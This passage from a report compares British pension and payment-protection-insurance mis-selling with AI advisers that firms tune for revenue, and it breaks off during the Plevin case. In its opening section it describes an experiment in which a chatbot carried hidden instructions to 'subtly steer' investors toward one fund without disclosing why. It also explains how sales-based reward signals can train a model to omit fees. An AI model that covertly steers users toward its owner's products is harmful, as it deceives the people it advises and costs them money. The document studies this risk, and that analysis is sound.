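# What past pension and insurance mis-selling scandals suggest about commercially tuned AI advisers

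## What is mis-selling, and what is a commercially tuned AI adviser?

Mis-selling means selling a customer a financial product that does not suit them, or selling it on the basis of misleading or missing information. Three well-documented cases are personal pensions and payment protection insurance in Britain, and annuities in the United States. In all three, firms paid or judged their sellers by what they sold. Many people now ask an AI system which pension, fund or policy to choose, and some of these systems belong to companies with products to sell. A commercially tuned AI adviser is an AI system that gives product advice and that its owner has trained, instructed or selected partly to raise the owner's revenue.

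### A nurse and a chatbot

Amanda Pollock took out a personal pension in October 1989, as she finished three years of nurse training. A salesman from the insurer Legal & General had visited Bedford General Hospital and told her she would be better off outside the health service's pension scheme. Nowicka (1994), in *Sales pitch led nurse to transfer pension*, reported that Pollock and five colleagues signed up without realising that they would lose extra benefits for illness, injury and death in service. They also gave up a salary-linked pension, which depends on earnings and years of service, for a personal pension, which pays whatever the contributions have grown to after charges. The nurses' union later told Pollock that, since she meant to stay in the health service, she should have stayed in its scheme. She thought she had lost thousands of pounds.

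The chatbot comes from an experiment and not from a high-street bank. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked volunteers to pay a fixed sum into a fund in each of six periods. Two providers offered funds that followed the same made-up share index. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value; provider B took 6 units and 3%. For either fund, the payout is

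final value = (payment − purchase fee) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

The growth term is the same for both funds, so only the size of the payment determines which is better, whatever the market does. The funds break even at a payment of about 66.7 units. A is better below that and B above it. Economists call the worse fund a dominated product, because it leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome.

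Before choosing, some volunteers talked to a chatbot that the researchers presented as their bank's. These volunteers knew that another participant, standing in for the bank, could earn a bonus from their choice, but they didn't know which choice would trigger it. The chatbot had hidden instructions to "subtly steer" undecided investors toward one randomly chosen provider and never to mention the commitment.

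### Bad advice and bad luck

The Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator until 2013, defined mis-selling as "a failure to deliver fair outcomes for consumers". The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, repeated that wording in 2016 and gave misleading information and unsuitable recommendations as examples. Read literally, the definition depends on the outcome for the consumer, while the examples concern what the seller did during the sale.

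The experiment's numbers show why it is better to judge advice at the time of the sale than by how the investment turns out. The index rises 30% or falls 10% in each period. For an investor who pays in 100 units a period, fund B is the right choice. If the index falls six times running, a chance of about one in 1,400, that investor pays in 600 units and gets back 385, but the advice was still good. If the index rises six times, an investor who paid the same amount into fund A gets back 1,479 units and is probably delighted, though fund B would have paid 1,512.

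Mistakes in pension advice go unnoticed for longer. The Independent's *Back on winning pension terms* noted that many people wrongly persuaded by salesmen might never realise that their retirement income had suffered. Compensation, or redress, therefore requires comparing the advice the customer received with the advice they should have received. The Scottish Public Pensions Agency's *The Pensions Review 1994* explains that the official British pensions review's guidelines aimed to put people as nearly as possible in the position they would have been in without the bad advice.

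Suitability is the requirement that a recommendation fit the client's needs, means and tolerance of risk. Whether a product meets it depends on the client, so the same personal pension could be right for a self-employed plumber and wrong for Pollock. Insurers disputed that personal pensions were wrong for every nurse. Prudential's pensions manager, Steve Bee, argued in The Independent's *Pension advice proves bitter pill for NHS staff* that some nurses did not need extras such as a spouse's pension. Pollock's pension was unsuitable but not dominated, because a different career or a long enough boom in shares might have made it the better choice. Most real disputes are of this kind and are harder to settle than a comparison of two index funds.

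Commission is a payment, usually from the product's provider, that a seller or adviser receives for making a sale. It is a common source of conflicts of interest, in which the adviser or its owner gains from advice that is worse for the client. A conflict does not always lead to bad advice, because a seller on commission may still recommend the right product, out of conscience or because it happens to pay the highest commission.

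A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in the client's interest, and it is stricter than suitability. Funds A and B follow the same index, so under a minimal reading of suitability a seller could defend recommending either, but a fiduciary would have to recommend the one that leaves the client with more money. In the United States, investment advisers owe this duty, while a separate rule covers brokers' recommendations.

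### How a chat model is made and run

A chat model's owner can shape its answers to increase revenue at several stages, from the model's development to the point where a customer sees the answer. This possibility does not show that any firm has done so.

In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, over a vast amount of text and changes the numbers until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. The resulting model can continue a letter, a recipe or a page of pension advice, but it has no consistent manner or particular role. Revenue influences this stage least. The developer chooses the text, and a large share of marketing copy may affect what the model produces when someone asks about funds. But few companies can afford pre-training, so a bank will normally rent or adapt another company's model.

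Fine-tuning is further training of that model, on chosen examples or feedback, to change its behaviour. Staff may write sample conversations for it to imitate. Or the developer may have the model's answers scored and train it to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. This score is called a reward signal. It can come from customers' ratings, another AI system or events such as completed sales, so the choice of score can tie the model's training to revenue. Suppose a bank scores each chat by whether the customer bought a fund. Training will then reinforce whatever the model tended to do before a purchase. That might be explaining the fund clearly or failing to mention fees, and it can happen without anyone at the bank knowing which.

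Once the model is running, the operator (the company that deploys it) gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally cannot see. All of the commercial bias in the fund experiment came from this prompt. Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, without retraining it. Asked neutrally to pick the better fund for 1,000 randomly drawn payment amounts, it was right 99% of the time. A few lines of instruction made the same model promote a randomly chosen fund. Its bad recommendations therefore did not come from ignorance, though we can't be confident that the same was true of the salesman in Bedford.

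Operators also connect the model to data on current rates, fees and terms, and often to the customer's own account. The product catalogue limits what the chatbot can recommend. If it lists only the bank's own funds, the chatbot has no cheaper outside fund to recommend, even if its training and prompt are impartial. The operator also decides the order in which products appear, and other firms may pay for placement, as advertisers in chatbots already do.

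Finally, deployment metrics are the figures a firm uses to judge a live system, such as conversion rate (the share of chats that end in a sale), revenue per chat or customer retention. They affect the system's answers only through the people who act on them. For example, a manager who runs two versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one with the higher revenue per chat is selecting for sales. After many such rounds, the remaining version may steer customers towards products that benefit the firm, even though nobody instructed it to. In *AI and the future of retail financial services*, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's current regulator of financial firms' conduct, Mills (2026) warned that a commercial AI interface might look like neutral help while the system behind it serves engagement, conversion or revenue.

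### Three kinds of adviser

Which of these openings matters most depends on how the owner earns its money.

A regulated firm's own chatbot is the closest equivalent to the old sales force. Lloyds Banking Group had 7,000 staff try out an assistant for customers' spending, saving and investments, according to Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025). By April 2026 the bank was piloting an investment tool with a small group of customers through Scottish Widows, its pensions arm. Lloyds calls what the tool offers "guidance" rather than advice, according to Telecomlive's *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026). The distinction matters legally. A firm that owns such a chatbot earns from the products customers buy and from the balances they leave in place. Mills points out that a bank may have little reason to help a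 customer move to a competitor, so the bias to look for includes advice to stay as well as advice to buy.

The companies that own general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly have no pension or fund of their own to sell. They earn money from subscriptions and from businesses that use their models. But only 11% of the AI users in Mills's survey said that they paid for a tool for personal use or study, which gives these companies a reason to seek money from advertisers and commercial partners. An insurer and a price-comparison site already have their own apps inside ChatGPT, according to Mills, and since May 2026 OpenAI has let some American users connect their financial accounts. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, but it would probably regulate a tool that a firm sets up specifically to give financial advice, according to its *Young investors trust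 AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026).

The robo-adviser is older and simpler than a chat model. The customer fills in a questionnaire about age, goals and attitude to risk, and fixed rules turn the answers into a portfolio, which the system may then buy and rebalance. The owner usually charges a yearly percentage of the money under management, so it earns more when customers invest more and withdraw less. It also earns more if the rules fill portfolios with its own funds. This can create a conflict of interest, but the conflict is in rules that an inspector can read, and the same answers always produce the same portfolio. A chat model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that an inspector can't read in the same way, and two customers with identical finances may get different advice because they phrased the question differently.

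These categories overlap. Bank of America's assistant Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, chats with customers but draws on predefined responses. Wealthsimple, a Canadian company that began as a robo-adviser, has launched an assistant that can help move money and place trades (BNN Bloomberg, *Wealthsimple launches AI banking assistant that can help move money, place trades*, 2026).

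### How many people ask AI about money

For the review by Mills, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults online in April 2026. Mills reports that 16% of adults, or about 9 million people, use AI for financial matters. In Yonder's *AI Consumer Research*, however, the 16% is a share of the 92% of respondents who do at least one money task, such as budgeting or managing savings. The figure for all adults is therefore nearer to 15%. Among those who used AI for financial matters, 72% had it summarise or explain something and 61% had it suggest what they should do.

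People use AI more for decisions they might once have taken to an expert. In the past year, 34% of people who shopped for investments used AI to help, as did 29% of those who shopped for a pension, compared with 8% for car or home insurance. The figure was 45% for debt advice, but only about 100 people in the sample had sought any. Depending on the product, between 62% and 80% of users compared the AI's answer with other sources, and between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion. Of all respondents, 63% were highly concerned that AI would recommend products that benefit companies rather than themselves.

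Investors use AI far more than the general public. Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey run with the fund managers' trade body, covered 836 UK retail investors. It found that 54% had used AI for information about investing, and 43% would use it when choosing where to put their money. Use varied widely by age, from 78% of investors under 35 to 22% of those aged 55 and over. Only 11% had used AI to generate ideas on what to invest in, so the share whose purchases an AI adviser could have steered is probably much smaller than 54%. The FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments, and found that four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help.

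It is unknown how many of these people consulted a commercially tuned adviser, because Yonder asked about any "AI-enabled tool", which includes both a bank's own assistant and ChatGPT.

### People or rewards

Some features of the human scandals clearly depended on people. A salesman, unlike a chat model, has to earn a living. He may also fear a manager, and he can charm a room of newly qualified nurses or come to believe his own pitch. Other features may have depended only on a firm rewarding sales, keeping whatever produced them and dealing with customers who could not check the advice for years. Those conditions could persist even if software replaced every salesman, with a reward signal or a revenue metric replacing commission.

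The choice of remedy depends on how much of the harm came from each. Banning commission removes a motive for human advisers to mis-sell. It has no effect on an AI adviser, which isn't paid, unless the ban also covers the score the firm used to train it and the figures managers use to decide which version to keep.

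## How did sales pressure corrupt British pension advice?

When Amanda Pollock signed up in October 1989, personal pensions had been on sale for fifteen months. The Social Security Act 1986 had made them possible. It stopped employers from making membership of their pension schemes compulsory. It also let employees leave the state's earnings-related pension (SERPS) and put part of their national insurance contributions into a personal pension.

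Ministers wanted to cut the future cost of SERPS and to let people change jobs without losing pension rights. They also preferred individual ownership to large pension funds (Slattery, 2008, *The Impact of Regulation on the UK Retail Pensions Market*). The government made SERPS less generous and paid a bonus to people who left it. Early in 1988 it ran advertisements in which people freed themselves from handcuffs, chains and straitjackets that stood for the state and their employers' schemes. It rejected calls to limit what insurers could charge.

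Slattery found that critics had identified the main danger before the launch, warning that aggressive salespeople on commission would persuade employees to leave good schemes. The government responded with a second law, the Financial Services Act 1986, whose rules took effect in April 1988. *The Switch to Private Pension Plans for Teachers, 1982-2002* (Griggs, 2009) quotes Michael Portillo, then a junior minister, assuring Parliament that these rules required sellers to give "best advice". In theory, this protected Pollock well, since a seller would have to find out whether the client had a pension at work and explain what leaving it might cost.

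### How the sellers earned their money

The new rules divided sellers into independent advisers, who could recommend any company's products, and representatives, who sold for one insurer. Both depended mainly on commission, so a salesman earned money if he persuaded a teacher to take out a personal pension but nothing if he told her to stay in her existing scheme.

The Director General of Fair Trading, who headed Britain's competition regulator, objected to this arrangement from the start. According to Slattery, he pointed out that advisers had to act in the customer's interest but earned commission only if they made a sale. He also objected that insurers were competing on how much they paid advisers rather than on the price and quality of their pensions. An insurer that cut its charges by paying less commission risked losing the advisers who sold its policies.

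Customers could see little of this. Insurers had agreed on a maximum commission for independent advisers. An adviser who dealt with one of these insurers had to tell the client only that the commission was within the maximum, and had to state the maximum only if asked. The agreement ended in January 1990 after the Director General attacked it as anti-competitive, but full disclosure of commission and charges became compulsory only in January 1995. The financial regulators treated commission as the insurer's reward for an introduction and regarded the advice as free, and customers who shared that view had little reason to ask who was paying for it.

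Griggs reports that some insurers gave their salesmen one day of training, while others recruited teachers as agents, who left leaflets in their colleagues' pigeonholes. After the government announced the closure of 31 collieries in 1992, miners found notices from pension salesmen under their windscreen wipers. The firefighters' union warned its members early about the dangers of leaving their occupational scheme, and only 30 of about 40,000 took out a private pension. Firefighters may have differed from nurses and teachers in other ways, but the sales pitch seems to have worked poorly on people who had heard from someone who wasn't selling pensions.

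### What a worker gave up

Some customers left their employer's pension scheme while still in the job, and others never joined it. A third group had changed jobs and moved their benefits from their old employer's scheme into a personal pension.

Employees who left their employer's pension scheme but stayed in the job usually lost the employer's contribution. Ryley and Virgo (1999), in *Mis-selling of personal pension plans*, put this contribution at 4% to 6% of pay in most schemes and note that employers rarely paid into a personal pension instead. Teachers lost more, because their employers added 8.5% of salary to the 6% that teachers paid themselves, and the Treasury met the cost of keeping pensions in line with prices.

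They also lost a guarantee. A typical scheme paid one-sixtieth of final salary for each year of service, so 30 years' work earned a pension of half the final salary whatever the stock market did. If the scheme's investments did badly, the employer had to make up the difference. With a personal pension, customers took that risk. They also risked getting a poor rate from insurers at retirement, when they had to exchange the fund for an annuity, an income for life.

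As an illustration, take a worker whose employer would have contributed £1,500 a year for 20 years. If each payment goes in at the end of the year and grows at 5%, the worker gives up

£1,500 × (1.05²⁰ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ £49,600

before charges. An employer who paid 8.5% would contribute £1,500 on a salary of about £17,600, so this is not an extravagant case.

The seller's commission was much smaller than the worker's loss. Ryley and Virgo report that charges and commission together often took a third, or even half, of what the customer paid in during the first few years. Suppose the same worker puts £1,500 a year of their own money into the personal pension and these deductions last three years. The deductions total between £1,500 and £2,250, and the seller receives only part of that. They come out of the worker's own savings, so they add to the loss of employer contributions. Because the seller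 is paid early and the employer contributions are lost over two decades, a fair comparison discounts those contributions to the date of the sale. At 5% a year, they are worth about £18,700, more than eight times the highest total for deductions.

The example wrongly treats the employer's contributions as a pot belonging to the worker. A member of a final-salary scheme was promised a pension whose value depended on how long they stayed and how much their pay rose. Someone who left the job after two years might have lost little by opting out. But a real case suggests that the example does not exaggerate. Abbey Life had advised Jennifer Brown, a teacher from Dudley, to leave the teachers' scheme in 1989. Griggs reports that in 1993 Abbey Life paid £20,933 to put her back where she would have been had she stayed.

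### The Pensions Review

Trade unions took up cases like Brown's, and in 1993 the regulators examined 735 files on customers who had transferred benefits out of an old scheme. More than 90% of the files lacked evidence that the seller had substantially complied with the rules, and the reviewers classed nearly 40% as suspect or unsatisfactory. The reviewers did not interview customers or advisers, so the 90% may reflect bad record-keeping as much as bad advice. The 40% is more worrying because a suspect file had to contain actual signs of something wrong, such as a perverse recommendation.

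In October 1994 the Securities and Investments Board, then the chief regulator, ordered a past business review, in which firms re-examine their own old sales to find and compensate the people they harmed. It covered advice given between 29 April 1988 and 30 June 1994. The first phase dealt with customers who had died, retired or were close to retirement. The second began in 1999 and covered more than 800,000 others, most of them younger, according to a ministerial answer to Parliament (Hansard, 2000). Some commentators had thought the second phase too difficult to carry out. The regulator replied that firms already owed this money and that customers could otherwise pursue it through complaints or the courts, according to CMS Law-Now's *Pension review enters Phase 2* (1998).

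In each case, the firm first gathered the facts and decided whether the sale had broken the rules. If it had, the firm calculated the customer's loss and decided whether the bad advice had caused it. Patricia Hewitt, the Treasury minister in charge, told the Commons that firms had to judge suitability by the rules and market conditions on the day of the sale (Hansard, 1998). But they could sensibly measure the loss only by what had happened since.

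Most victims were years from retirement, so their loss had to be estimated. The firm first estimated the pension the customer would have received from the employer's scheme, using assumptions about pay rises and life expectancy. It then projected the growth of the personal pension fund and the annuity that the fund would buy. The difference, discounted to present value, was the loss. Where possible, the firm paid the employer's scheme to take the customer back. Otherwise it added money to the personal pension, which left the customer exposed to the market and tied to the company that had mis-sold the policy. Assuming higher growth reduced the amount a firm had to pay, and Ryley and Virgo, two lawyers who worked on these disputes, thought the growth assumptions were too optimistic.

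They also objected that each firm was judging its own sales, and that delay could save it money. A customer who changed jobs, retired through ill health or died while waiting could no longer rejoin the scheme, and the firm might then owe less. Firms were supposed to finish the urgent cases by the end of 1996, but Griggs reports that by then they had fully reviewed only 5% of the 400,000 cases first identified as priorities. Insurers said they had trouble getting information from employers' schemes, but the regulator blamed the firms' own questionnaires and issued guidelines that cut them from 200 questions to eight.

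After the change of government in 1997, ministers began publishing each large firm's progress. A table in Hansard covers 29 firms up to September 1998. Royal London had completed all of its cases, and Legal & General, which sold Pollock her pension, had completed 93%. Countrywide had completed the smallest share, 60%, and even that overstated its progress because "completed" included people whom the firm had excluded from the review. Only 106 of Countrywide's 5,020 customers, about 2%, had accepted compensation.

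By November 1998 firms had resolved more than three-quarters of the priority cases, progress that Hewitt credited to her predecessor and the regulators. It is hard to say how much publicly naming firms achieved, because they also faced fines and had a simpler procedure to follow. By January 1999 the regulators had imposed 248 fines totalling just over £5.7 million, a small sum for an industry facing billions in compensation.

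Some firms continued to miss victims. Royal & Sun Alliance failed to identify 13,500 people to whom it owed more than £32 million, and the Financial Services Authority (FSA) fined it £1.35 million, according to Investment Executive's *Record fine for Royal & Sun Alliance*. The FSA (2002) accepted that the company had not set out to avoid paying. But a firm checking its own files saves money whenever it misses someone it owes, even through carelessness.

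### What the totals count

The last official count, in Hansard (2004), gives 1,618,686 cases of mis-selling, of which 1,118,885 involved a loss to the customer. A separate compensation scheme for customers of failed firms had made offers in another 18,746 cases. The 1.6 million figure probably counts all cases reviewed, although the minister's answer called them mis-selling. Hansard (2002) gives 1,570,079 cases that had gone through the review and 41,028 still waiting, which add up to almost the same total. It is safer to say that about 1.1 million sales left the customer worse off.

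Estimates of the scandal's cost differ because some cover only compensation and others include administration. Professional Pensions reported compensation of £11.8 billion for 1.7 million people, but the second figure appears to be the number of cases reviewed, since far fewer people had suffered a loss. If the £11.8 billion went to the 1.1 million or so who had, they received roughly £10,500 each on average. The Evidence-Based Investor puts the total cost of clearing up the scandal at about £13.5 billion. The regulator's estimates in Compliance Monitor's *Pensions review update* add up to that figure, with £4 billion in compensation for the first phase, £7.5 billion for the second and £2 billion in administration.

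The people who had done the selling paid little of this. Quentin Davies, an opposition MP, complained in the 1998 debate that other policyholders were bearing 90% of the cost at companies with shareholders and all of it at mutual insurers, which their policyholders own. He said the salesmen and managers had got away "scot free". Hewitt answered that the cost fell on those who had profited, and that some of the people responsible had lost their jobs.

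### The sellers' defence

In the sellers' defence, they were repeating a message that the government itself had broadcast on television, with a bonus attached. Many had too little training to compare a final-salary pension with an investment fund, so they may have given bad advice in good faith. Ryley and Virgo attribute the bad sales to careless advisers as well as to advisers chasing commission.

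The rules were also new, and Slattery records that the chief regulator started to rewrite them almost as soon as they came into force because firms found them complex and unclear. The insurers' regulator did not state plainly until 1992 that a seller should start by assuming that leaving a final-salary scheme was not the best advice, and by then most of the sales had taken place. Independent advisers complained that the review was judging them by later standards. Hewitt replied that the duties to recommend suitable products and keep records had applied all along. She was right about the duties, but the advisers could fairly say that nobody had spelled out what counted as suitable for a client such as a nurse in a final-salary scheme.

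Personal pensions did not harm everyone who bought one. The FSA later investigated the eight million policies people had used to leave SERPS and found no evidence of widespread mis-selling. It identified about 120,000 sales, or 1.5%, in which the customer was above the age at which the industry thought leaving made sense. Commission was common throughout the industry, but it did the most damage when customers already had a much better pension. People who left SERPS were giving up part of a state pension, and many of them were young enough to gain from the exchange.

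### The steelworkers

The same kind of harm returned in 2017, under much clearer rules. A 2015 law had given people more freedom over how they drew their pension savings, but members of a guaranteed scheme could use that freedom only by transferring out. Anyone with a pension worth more than £30,000 had to take regulated advice first. In its guidance, the regulator told advisers to assume that a transfer would usually be unsuitable.

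In 2017 the struggling steelmaker Tata Steel UK separated from the British Steel Pension Scheme, and members had a few months to decide what to do. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel Pension Scheme* (2022) found that 7,834 members transferred out, taking £2.8 billion, an average of £365,000 each. Most advisers earned a fee only if the client transferred. The client paid this fee, whereas insurers had paid the commission in 1988, but advisers had much the same incentive to recommend leaving.

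Of the steelworkers who took advice, 79% transferred out. This doesn't prove that advisers talked them into it, since people who already wanted to leave were more likely to see an adviser. The regulator's file review is better evidence. The regulator judged the advice unsuitable in 47% of cases and could not tell in another 32%. Across the wider market for such transfers, 17% of advice was unsuitable. Advisers elsewhere could charge in the same way, so the fee alone does not explain why the steelworkers fared so much worse. Many of them distrusted their employer and had never used an adviser before, and local firms had little experience of handling so many transfers.

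The FCA was poorly placed to notice the problem. Only five of the estimated 369 firms that advised the steelworkers were large enough to have regular contact with it, and it had no data on how many members were asking to transfer.

Compensation at first depended on complaints, and by March 2022 only a quarter of those advised to transfer had complained. One steelworker told the FCA that a complaint would put him "in an awkward position" with his adviser. If the adviser's firm had collapsed, the industry's compensation scheme paid claimants at most £50,000 or £85,000, depending on when the firm failed. The average loss on the claims it resolved was £82,600. The National Audit Office put the resulting shortfall at £18 million.

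Later in 2022 the FCA ordered the remaining firms to review their advice whether or not the client had complained. The firms rated 49% of it unsuitable, according to the FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024). This compulsory scheme produced offers of only £8.7 million, to 360 people. The first estimate had been £50 million, according to Pensions Age's *Former BSPS members left 'disappointed' as FCA redress scheme pays out £8.7m*. Annuities had become cheaper in the meantime, so it cost less to replace the income a member had given up. In 70% of the unsuitable cases the calculated loss was zero. In total, 1,870 former members received offers worth about £106 million, including those from earlier complaints and claims.

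The regulator's conduct is still in dispute. The Complaints Commissioner (2026), who investigates complaints against the FCA, found that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve". The Commissioner wrote that it had known about the conflict of interest in these fees but did not ban them until October 2020. The FCA (2026) rejected the finding, saying that it could not have imposed a ban without consultation and that 54% of the advice had been suitable. The 54% appears to include the unclear files, because the earlier review had found only 21% that were neither unsuitable nor unclear.

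The Commissioner also questioned whether the payments had restored anyone to their original financial position. Each payment was based on the price of an annuity on a particular day, but many of the steelworkers were too young to buy one. They have to invest the money until they retire, and they won't know until then whether it was enough.

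## How did bonuses and hidden commission drive the sale of payment protection insurance?

Unlike the steelworkers, who had gone to an adviser to talk about their pensions, most people who bought payment protection insurance (PPI) had gone to a lender for something else. PPI covered the repayments on a loan, credit card or mortgage if the borrower had an accident, fell ill or lost their job, and many policies also paid out on death. Lenders usually offered it while arranging the credit.

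Thomas (2016), in *The impact of PPI mis-selling on the Financial Ombudsman Service*, reviewed how the free service that settles customers' complaints against financial firms coped with the scandal. He cites an official estimate that firms sold 45 million policies between 1990 and 2010, for £44 billion in premiums. Thomas did not think the insurance itself was a bad idea, since a borrower with a large mortgage, no savings and an insecure job might well want it at a fair price.

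### Cover that some buyers could not use

The policies contained exclusions that sellers often failed to explain. The Independent reported in 2008 that many customers had found they could not claim because they were self-employed or had a medical condition. Payments to successful claimants usually lasted a year or less. PPI could add £3,000 to a £7,500 loan. With a single-premium policy, the borrower owed the whole premium from the first day and paid interest on it. Someone who could never claim would always have been better off without PPI, so for them it was a dominated product, unlike Amanda Pollock's pension.

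In 1997 the insurance ombudsman reported that insurers were rejecting claims because of exclusions that nobody had made clear to customers, and the consumer magazine *Which?* raised the same problem a year later. The FSA did not take over regulating PPI sales until January 2005, and according to Thomas, firms had sold two-thirds of the policies by that year.

PPI customers got little back in claims. The Competition Commission put the claims ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out, at 14% for PPI in 2008, compared with 54% for home insurance. A low ratio can mean that few people are losing their jobs, so the recession of 2009 was a better test. The Competition Commission's *Developments in PPI markets since the 2009 report* shows the average ratio rising to 34% that year. Mortgage policies paid out 76% of premiums, which is respectable for any insurance. Policies on personal loans,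 for years the biggest seller, paid out 28%, and those on credit cards about 20% or less.

### Insurance at the loan desk

Customers arranging loans were poorly placed to compare insurance. Many did not know that they could buy PPI elsewhere, and few compared prices or terms, according to the Competition Commission's *PPI — Final Report* (2009). Policies differed in what they covered, sellers quoted premiums in different ways, and getting an accurate price took time. In a 2007 survey cited in the Competition Commission's *Payment protection insurance market investigation* (2010), between 25% and 47% of buyers, depending on the type of policy, thought that the insurance would help them get the loan. Thomas adds that some sellers told customers PPI was compulsory, and that many customers did not know they had bought it.

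In 2003 the largest lenders sold PPI with 58% of their personal loans and 83% of their second mortgages. The Commission concluded that each lender had an effective monopoly over its own borrowers, and in 2009 it decided to ban lenders from selling PPI within seven days of the loan. Customers could still come back of their own accord to buy it after 24 hours.

Barclays appealed, and a tribunal agreed that the Commission had overlooked the convenience of buying both products together. New research found that 50% to 60% of customers would find a gap between the two sales inconvenient, while 30% to 36% would prefer it. The Commission kept the ban for most types of PPI. One firm that had left the market said separating the sales would destroy its success rate. Its customers may still have wanted the insurance. The insurer AXA pointed to experiments in which even short delays stopped people from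 doing things they had meant to do.

### What the insurer paid the lender

Two separate payments rewarded each sale. The insurer paid the lender a commission, and the lender paid bonuses to its own staff.

The commission was typically 50% to 80% of the premium for policies on personal loans and credit cards, and 40% to 65% for policies on mortgages. Many lenders also received a share of what was left after the insurer paid claims and expenses, so they earned slightly more from customers who never claimed, including those who were ineligible to claim. This profit share was usually small, and in one set of contracts it made up 15% of the lender's income.

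From 2005 to 2009 the largest sellers earned £4,986 million from personal-loan PPI and sold about 7.8 million policies. That is roughly £640 a policy, and the Competition Commission estimated that each policy cost £100 to sell. After a charge for capital, the sellers kept about 62p of every pound customers paid in premiums.

The same pattern held for PPI as a whole. Retail Banker International quotes the Commission's estimate that the 12 largest sellers made £1.4 billion in profit above their cost of capital in 2006, on premiums of £3.5 billion. The equivalent profit for 2008 was nearly £1.1 billion, a return on equity of 510%. That percentage is so high partly because selling another company's insurance requires little capital (the Commission assumed 12% of revenue), so the profit in pounds is a better guide.

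Bank executives told a parliamentary inquiry that PPI income had supported artificially cheap credit. The Competition Commission accepted that customers would lose some of this benefit under its ban. So PPI profits probably overstate what the banks gained from lending and insurance together. But it also means that customers who bought the insurance were subsidising the loans of those who refused it.

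### What the lender paid its staff

Insurers paid commission to lenders, which passed on part of the incentive to their sales staff through bonuses and targets. Thomas cites evidence from *Which?* that some employees earned six times more commission for selling a loan with PPI than for selling the loan alone.

The FSA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2012) gives more examples. At Liverpool Victoria Banking Services, bonuses could reach two-thirds of base salary, and team leaders earned more when their teams sold more PPI. Alliance & Leicester paid advisers according to the number and value of the policies they sold and how far they exceeded their targets. Another firm offered a bonus of up to 100% of salary for selling loans and PPI, but paid none of it unless the worker sold PPI to at least half of all customers. The firm set that quota without knowing how many future borrowers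 would be self-employed or already have enough cover.

These cases came from earlier investigations. For the 2012 review, the FSA examined how 22 banks, insurers and other firms paid their in-house sales teams between September 2010 and September 2011. The teams sold investments, mortgages and several kinds of insurance. The FSA had been warning firms about bonuses for years, but at 20 of the 22 it still found features of the pay schemes that made mis-selling more likely. It judged the risk significant at six of those 20, and 11 of the 20 were not controlling the risk properly. The 22 firms were not a random sample, and the FSA was judging the design of the schemes rather than counting bad sales.

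### One more sale before the end of the month

The FSA was especially concerned about retrospective accelerators. When a worker reached a target, the firm raised the bonus on every sale they had already made in that period. At one firm, this could multiply the bonus for the whole month by up to eight.

Suppose a firm pays a worker £5 for each policy sold, or £40 for each if the worker sells 40 in a month. Only the eightfold increase comes from the FSA's example. The table compares this scheme with a flat rate and with an ordinary accelerator, which pays more only for later sales.

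| Policies sold in the month | £5 for every sale | £5, then £40 from the 40th sale | £40 for every sale after reaching 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | £195 | £195 | £195 |
| 40 | £200 | £235 | £1,600 |
| 41 | £205 | £275 | £1,640 |

The 40th sale earns the worker £5 under the first scheme, £40 under the second and £1,405 under the third. In general, for a basic bonus *r*, a multiplier *m* and a target of *T* sales,

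value of the sale that reaches the target = *r* × [(*m* − 1) × *T* + 1]

Even a multiplier of two would make the 40th sale worth £205, or 41 times the usual bonus. The temptation also depends on the date. On the last afternoon of the month, a worker with 20 sales has little reason to push, while a colleague with 39 would earn £1,405 from one more sale, and the customer cannot tell which of them has answered the phone.

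The scheme is cheap for the lender. If these were personal-loan policies earning it about £640 each, 40 of them would bring in about £25,600, of which the worker would receive £1,600. The lender loses money on the 40th sale taken alone, but it has probably gained several other sales from staff trying to reach 40.

Other pay schemes had the same effect. One firm gave up to £10,000 to the first 21 people to reach a target, so a worker who spent longer explaining exclusions risked missing the bonus. Another reviewed basic salaries every quarter, and its highest band paid more than three times its lowest. When the FSA looked at advisers at that firm who were close to dropping a band, it found several making many sales at the end of the quarter, some of them to relatives. One had cut corners to rush through six sales in the last few days. This is more direct evidence than a list of risky scheme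 features, because the bad practice appeared when advisers had the strongest financial reason for it.

### Checks that missed the bad sales

Many firms said they also rewarded quality. At one, an adviser whose files failed inspection lost a quarterly bonus but kept monthly bonuses that could exceed £7,000 over the same three months. A second firm had a "quality gateway" meant to stop payments to poor sellers, but staff could fail any number of checks for incorrect advice and still qualify if they did well enough on the other measures. A third doubled the monthly bonus for anyone who made no more than one mistake, and counted withholding key product information the same as getting a customer's name wrong.

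Managers often checked the sales of staff whose results determined the managers' own bonuses. Some firms observed staff during training assessments, which tested whether they could sell properly but revealed little about how they sold unobserved. One firm relied on calling customers after the sale and asking mainly whether they were satisfied, but customers who had misunderstood the policy could truthfully say they were.

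Recorded calls were more useful. On one, the FSA heard sales staff agree to overcharge a customer so that one of them could meet a target. "I'll end up with about a thousand pounds," the salesperson said. Few firms had worked out how to monitor face-to-face conversations. Some bonus schemes were so complicated that the managers responsible did not understand them. After the review, the FSA issued guidance in January 2013 on how firms should manage such schemes.

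### Susan Plevin's premium

Sellers hid from customers both the staff bonuses and the much larger commission behind them. A court case over one policy made the size of that commission a ground for compensation.

In 2006 Susan Plevin, a widowed college lecturer aged 59, answered a leaflet from a credit broker called LLP Processing. The broker arranged a ten-year loan of £34,000 from the lender Paragon and five years of PPI from the insurer Norwich Union. Paragon added the £5,780 premium to the loan. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance Limited* (2014), the broker took £1,870 of the premium and Paragon kept £2,280. Their commission made up 71.8% of the premium, leaving £1,630 for Norwich Union. Plevin received a borrowers' guide stating that the lender paid commission, but nobody told her how much or to whom.

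She also argued that the policy did not suit her. She had no dependants, she already had life insurance, and her job came with generous sickness and redundancy benefits.

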